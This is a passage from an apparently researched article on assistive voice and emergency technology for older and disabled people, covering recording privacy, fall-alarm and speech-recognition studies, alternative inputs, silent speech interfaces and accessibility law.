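Memoro has to record before anyone knows which details will matter, so it stores what visitors, relatives and doctors say along with the wearer's own words. Zulfikar and colleagues assumed that everyone had consented, and they note that recording people without their knowledge is illegal in some places. They suggest letting people opt out, erasing material on request, and storing short notes instead of full transcripts, but the prototype does none of this. Consent is harder to obtain when the wearer has dementia, because they may forget that the device is recording and not warn visitors.

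In Jawaid and colleagues' survey, 46 of 50 people were at least slightly concerned about privacy, but 32 answered "yes" or "maybe" to an assistant that would listen with their consent. Jawaid and colleagues conclude that people will accept recording if they keep control of it, and they changed REMORA's design accordingly. An early version spread each memory across three databases, so a deleted memory could remain in one of them. The current version stores all memories in one database and deletes each in a single step. They have not tested these protections with bystanders.

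MIT Media Lab reports that the ten older adults who wore Memoro V2 came to see constant recording as part of the device's value rather than an intrusion. They had agreed to wear it and benefited from it, while their friends and families, who did not benefit, may feel differently. Most of MemPal's testers were willing to share its activity diary with a carer or doctor, but one would not want "constant monitoring" and said that it should depend on how much supervision a person needs.

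Storing notes or transcripts and deleting the audio protects other people's privacy, but it makes errors harder to correct for people whose speech is often misrecognised. Jawaid and colleagues say that users who doubt an answer can read the passage it came from. But that passage is also a transcript, so if the recogniser transcribed "Maureen" as "Doreen", the passage will contain the same mistake. A relative who understands the speaker could correct it from the original recording, but the household would then have to keep recordings of every visitor's voice.

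## Buttons, screens and silent speech in place of the voice

When a memory assistant guesses the wrong question, the user usually loses a few seconds. If someone has fallen and can't get up, a misheard request can leave them on the floor for hours. Emergency pendants avoid this risk by not using speech recognition. The wearer presses a button on a neck cord or wrist strap, and a person at a call centre answers through a loudspeaker. If the caller's speech is slurred, that person can ask again.

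### What older callers say in an emergency

*Exploratory analysis of real personal emergency response call conversations* (Young, Rochon and Mihailidis, 2016) examines 72 calls to a Canadian pendant service from 2008 and 2009. Older subscribers, aged about 82 on average, made 50 of the calls, and carers made the other 22.

| | Older callers | Carers |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the first turn | 8.2 | 15.3 |
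| Words per minute in the first turn | 123 | 156 |
| Words per turn over the whole call | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| One-word utterances per call | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Older callers said less at a time and spoke more slowly. Some of that slowness may be hesitation before speaking, because the researchers timed the first turn from the end of the call taker's question. In 17 of 49 calls, more than a tenth of the older caller's words were "um"s, false starts or repetitions.

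Young and colleagues hoped that an automated system could use such differences to tell who was calling. A rule based on the first turn correctly classified 68% of the calls they hadn't used to develop it, but always guessing "older adult" would have been right 69% of the time.

The callers' requests are more useful to a designer. When a call taker offered one woman an ambulance, she said no because she wanted paramedics to check her over at home. Another caller, who was vomiting, turned down an ambulance and asked for her daughter. A system that recognized every word could still end such a call too early if it took "no" to mean the caller needed no help.

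### Early attempts to automate the call

The same Toronto laboratory had already built a system that asked only yes-or-no questions. In *Development of an automated speech recognition interface for personal emergency response systems*, Hamill, Young and colleagues (2009) put eight microphones on a ceiling and assumed that a separate sensor would detect the fall. The system then asked whether the person needed an ambulance, a relative or nobody. In tests with nine adults aged 20 to 30, it recognised "yes" and "no" correctly every time in a quiet room and between 83% and 89% of the time when a recording of a boiling kettle played.

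Four people then acted out three situations each. The recogniser got 11 of their 52 words wrong, mostly because they answered before the question had finished, when the microphone was off. All 12 conversations still ended with the right action because the system asked for confirmation before acting.

Hamill and colleagues calculated that two errors in a row would still happen about 4.5% of the time (0.21 × 0.21), which they considered far too often. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but if the recogniser regularly mistakes someone's "no" for "yes", the confirmation would often fail for the same reason as the first answer. Their advice to connect the person to a human operator whenever there is doubt is therefore even more important for people with slurred speech.

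A French system called CirdoX listened for calls for help without waiting for a sensor. Vacher, Aman and colleagues tested it in a model flat with four older adults and 13 younger people in suits that hampered their movement, sight and hearing (*Making emergency calls more accessible to older adults*, 2019). Participants acted out falls and called for help. The software separated speech from other noise, transcribed it, and compared the transcript with a list of emergency phrases.

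Of 277 calls for help, the software discarded 73 as noise and failed to match another 45 with an emergency phrase, so only 159 (57%) would have raised an alarm. Vacher and colleagues report a call error rate of only 27%, but this appears to leave out the 73 discarded calls. It matches the 45 unmatched calls plus 11 false alarms, divided by the 204 calls that reached the recogniser.

Falling made calls harder to detect. The software classified 86% of clean speech as speech, but only 43% of speech that overlapped the sound of the fall. It also discarded short cries such as "aïe" and "j'ai mal" ("it hurts"). A later recogniser, trained partly on acted distress, cut the call error rate to 24%, but the researchers tested it on recordings already labelled by hand. The rate was 28% for the four older adults and ranged from 5% to 71% across all participants. The worst result came from someone who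 almost screamed. None of the tests included people with voice disorders.

Current recognisers are far better than the ones in these experiments, and some newer designs don't need a transcript. *DESAMO* (2025) describes a home device that regularly sends short stretches of sound to a language model that accepts audio, to detect falls and cries for help. In one example, a version of Whisper transcribed "decrease the heating" as "to increase the heating", while the audio model chose the right action. The design could help in cases like this, but one example doesn't show how often.

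Developers also have few realistic recordings to train and test on. Young and Mihalidis addressed this in *The CARES Corpus* by collecting read and spontaneous speech, mainly from older adults. *TaigiSpeech* (2026) adds emergency and smart-home speech from people aged 54 to 78. It notes that actors performed the CARES emergencies and that an earlier French collection included nobody over 61. Acted distress is a reasonable substitute because frightening older people to record them would be unethical, but it may miss the effects of pain or a stroke.

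The best evidence from ordinary homes concerns false alarms. Jang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, gave smart speakers to 100 older people in rural South Korea for about seven months. Saying "Help me" connected them to a control centre. All three connections were false alarms, in which the speaker had mistaken something else for the phrase. That is a low rate over roughly 20,000 days of service, but no participant had a real emergency that needed the system, so the study can't show whether it would have detected one. The researchers had also excluded 59 people because of cognitive impairment and 128 because of hearing loss.

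### When nobody presses the button

A pendant button works regardless of accent or slurring, and a person can press it without having to find words. Its main weakness is that people often don't press it. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling*, followed 110 people over 90 in Cambridge for a year. They recorded 141 falls in which a person with some kind of call alarm was alone and couldn't get up. In 113 of these (80%), the person didn't use the alarm.

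When people used the alarm, help usually came soon. People activated an alarm after 28 such falls, and only one or perhaps two of those falls led to an hour or more on the floor. In 37 of the 38 falls where people had an alarm and spent more than an hour on the floor, they did not use it.

Voice control could solve some of the problems that kept people from using their pendants. One person had taken the pendant off for bed, couldn't reach the bedside table, and spent the night on the floor. Another kept it on the back of a chair. But a smart speaker wouldn't have changed the mind of the woman who was wearing her pendant and didn't press it for fear of going to hospital, or of the person who wanted to get up without help.

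Memory loss is a harder problem. Participants with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of lying on the floor for a long time, after adjustment for age, sex and mobility, but the estimate is imprecise (2 to 31) because the sample was small. Fleming and Brayne suggest that these people are the least likely to summon help. Someone who forgets that a pendant can call for help may not remember that a speaker can do this either.

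After a fall, even people who use their alarm may need a minute or more to do so. *Fall incidents unraveled* analysed video of 26 real falls by three frail older people. They used an alarm after 14 of the falls, on average 70 seconds after landing. A system that cancels the alert if the person doesn't answer "Do you need help?" within ten seconds would therefore be dangerous.

A safer design calls for help when the person doesn't answer. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged home robot that checks on a person after a sudden drop, prolonged lying, prolonged eye closure or distressed speech. The person can confirm that they are safe or ask for help at once, and the robot starts its emergency response if they don't answer in the time allowed. A device should stay silent by default when it is considering an unrequested reminder, but a missed fall does much more harm than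 an unnecessary call.

Buttons also cause false alarms. A call-centre manager quoted by Hamill and colleagues said false alarms could make up as many as 85% of calls. Some older women who owned pendants resented having a stranger's voice suddenly speak in their home.

### What each kind of input asks of the user

For everyday requests, the simplest change is to keep speech but replace the wake word with a button, which many of Amazon's Echo speakers already have. If the user presses once to start and again to stop, the button also replaces end-of-speech detection, so a long pause to find a word no longer ends the request. Holding a button down throughout a sentence, as Memoro requires, is harder with a weak or shaking hand. Neither kind of button improves recognition of the words, and someone in bed across the room can't reach a button on the speaker.

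The other inputs remove the need for speech but add other demands. The table lists the likely difficulties, inferred from what each input requires rather than from tests.

| Input | Tremor or weak hands | Poor sight | Memory loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large button | Usually manageable within reach | Can be found by touch | The user must remember what it does |
| Touchscreen | Missed and repeated taps | Needs large symbols or spoken labels | Pictures can prompt; menus can confuse |
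| Typing | Slow, with many mistakes | Difficult without magnification | The user must find and spell the words |
| Gaze | No hands needed, but the head must stay fairly steady | Often unsuitable | The user must learn how to select |
| Gesture | Shaking can hide or imitate a gesture | No screen needed | The user must recall the movement |

Gaze control uses a camera to estimate where on a screen someone is looking. The user typically selects an item by looking at it for a set time, which the software must distinguish from reading. People with advanced ALS often rely on gaze because they can usually still move their eyes after losing speech and hand movement. Gaze may be the least practical choice for an older person with cataracts or damaged central vision. Gesture control uses a camera or a watch to detect hand or arm movements, but a small set of movements can't express an unexpected request.

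Pictures can also make up for a missing word, as they did for lost objects in MemPal. Someone with aphasia can choose the bedroom lamp from a picture on a screen without naming it. This works best when the choices are few and familiar, and it can't replace an open question about a medicine.

### Tests with disabled and older users

For *Design recommendations based on speech analysis for disability-friendly interfaces* (2023), Vigouroux, Vella and colleagues invited seven disabled people aged 18 to 72 to a smart flat near Toulouse, where they could operate lights, shutters and a television by voice through Alexa or on a touchscreen. The recogniser got 76% of their 146 spoken requests right.

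Two people with cerebral palsy and impaired speech had almost all the trouble with speech recognition. The recogniser failed on about half of one woman's 47 requests, and a researcher had to wake the device for her. It failed on all four attempts by a 19-year-old man, who then switched to touch. Of the other five people, one had no errors and four had error rates of about 12%.

The man needed touch as a fallback but would have preferred voice if it had worked, because it would take less effort when he was tired. The woman wanted touch available because speaking became difficult when she was tired. A permanent choice made at set-up would suit neither of them. Five of the seven participants preferred speech overall.

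Vigouroux and colleagues propose a physical or on-screen button that plays a recorded wake word for people who can't say "Alexa" clearly. It would work with an ordinary smart speaker. The button could also play whole recorded commands, so one press could turn off the light. The researchers tested neither version.

Timing also caused errors, as some participants spoke before the device was ready and others waited too long. A button would solve this only if it gave a clear signal, preferably a sound as well as a light. Some users may still find the timing hard. Masina and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with Alzheimer's disease struggled with the pace a voice-controlled robot imposed.

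For people with memory problems, a voice recorder may work without speech recognition, because they can play back their own voice saying "ring the dentist". LeadingAge's *Apps Can Aid Older Adults with Mild Dementia* reports on a four-week study at Baylor University with 52 people who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Voice recorder apps and reminder apps on a smartphone helped them carry out tasks they had intended to do. People using a recorder still have to remember to make the note and play it back.

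A watch is harder to misplace than a phone. Cohn and colleagues mention I-Wear, which lets people with mild cognitive impairment record spoken notes on an Apple Watch. In *MyMove*, Kim, Lazar and colleagues (2022) built a similar recorder for older adults to describe their physical activity. The wearer starts a report from the watch face, speaks, reviews the recording and submits it, and the watch shows a confirmation. Reviewing the recording gives people a chance to notice a cut-off sentence, which a smart speaker without a screen doesn't offer, but it also adds a step that they may forget to finish.

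Other studies suggest caution about watches. Sanders and Boot (2023), in *Usability of the Smartwatch as a Reminder Aid for Older Adults*, asked 27 older adults, some with cognitive impairment, to use watch reminders to complete a daily survey for ten days. The participants rated the watch's usability relatively low. *Smartwatch-Based Interventions for People With Dementia* found only three earlier studies of interactive watches that supported daily activities for people with dementia.

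Carers do not always favour buttons. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* tested tablet prompts for household tasks, and participants suggested letting users move to the next step by voice instead of pressing the screen. Care partners also wanted a larger device fixed in one place so that nobody could lose it. These requests make sense for someone whose hands are wet or full. Offering both voice and touch would cover more situations, as long as each works without the other.

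People with dementia may keep paper habits longer than newer skills. *User experience and acceptance of a device assisting persons with dementia* describes a system that uses two electronic-paper tablets with handwriting recognition, modelled on the calendars and notebooks that many people with dementia already use. Handwriting avoids speech recognition errors, but a tremor may cause similar errors because it changes letters much as dysarthria changes sounds.

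### Silent speech

Silent speech systems are meant to let people communicate as quickly as they would by talking, without using their voice. When a person forms words, the brain sends signals through nerves to the muscles of the jaw, tongue, lips and throat. Electrodes on the skin can pick up the resulting electrical activity even when the person makes no sound, and software learns which patterns go with which words. Other systems use cameras, ultrasound or motion sensors to follow the movements of the mouth.

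AlterEgo, a wearable device that Arnav Kapur and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab presented in 2018, read signals through electrodes along the jaw and face. The wearer said words internally, with little or no visible movement, and heard replies through bone conduction. Ten people tested it after spending around 15 minutes adapting it to their own signals. Median accuracy was 92%, but each application recognized only about 20 words.

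A trial that Kapur and colleagues published in 2020 is more relevant to impaired speech because it involved three people with multiple sclerosis who had dysphonia, a voice disorder. Each silently repeated 15 sentences ten times, and a program trained on that person's signals identified the sentence correctly about 81% of the time on average, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But the program only chose from those 15 sentences, so it worked more like a board of 15 buttons than a speech recogniser.

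Vocabularies have since grown much larger. In 2024, Tyler Benster and colleagues reached a word error rate of 12.2% on silent sentences with an open vocabulary, down from a previous best of 28.8%. They used a language model to help choose between possible transcripts. The recordings came from one healthy speaker who had supplied nearly 20 hours of muscle signals, so the result shows what is possible under good conditions. An older person would need a system that works after far less training and despite small day-to-day changes in electrode position.

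Whether silent speech can help someone depends on where the damage is:

- If the vocal folds no longer work but the mouth moves normally, most of the useful signals remain. This is the most promising case.
- If a stroke or Parkinson's disease has weakened the mouth as well, the signals change too. A personalised system might learn them if they are consistent, as personalised recognisers do with slurred sound.
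- In ALS, the signals fade as the disease progresses. The system would need repeated retraining and would eventually stop working.
- In aphasia, the difficulty lies in finding the words, so reading the muscles doesn't solve it.

Implants that read brain activity bypass the muscles used for speech. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis reported that one such implant let a man with ALS communicate with about 97% of words correct from a vocabulary of 125,000. The implant required brain surgery, which few people would accept just to control household devices. For most older adults with slurred speech, a button or a personalised speech recogniser is a much more realistic choice today.

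### What accessibility law requires

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied to new products and services since June 2025, says that covered products requiring vocal input must offer at least one way of operating them without the voice. EN 301 549, the European technical standard for accessible digital technology, describes the same need under the heading of limited or no vocal capability.

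The Act's list of products does not name smart speakers. It includes general-purpose computers, phones and other interactive devices that people use for calls, and equipment for watching audiovisual media. The Act's introductory text excludes specialised computers inside consumer electronics. A speaker that only plays music and switches lights is therefore probably not covered, while one that makes calls or has a screen for video is more likely to be. Regulators or courts would have to settle the borderline cases.

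The Act also covers calls to 112, the European emergency number. Where the rules apply, emergency centres will have to accept text as well as voice, by a deadline that countries may extend to June 2027. Someone who can't speak because of a stroke but can still type could then text for help.

In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires technology that federal agencies buy or use to have at least one mode that doesn't need speech. It doesn't apply to a smart speaker that a family buys for a grandmother. Federal communications rules set a similar requirement for calling and messaging products, where achievable. These rules could apply to a smart speaker's calling functions but not to its control of lights or reminders.

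None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for accented or slurred speech. A company can comply by offering a phone app alongside the speaker, even if the recogniser fails on every sentence. The app is a real alternative for a person with clear sight and steady hands, but someone whose stroke has affected both speech and hands may be unable to use either the app or the voice control.
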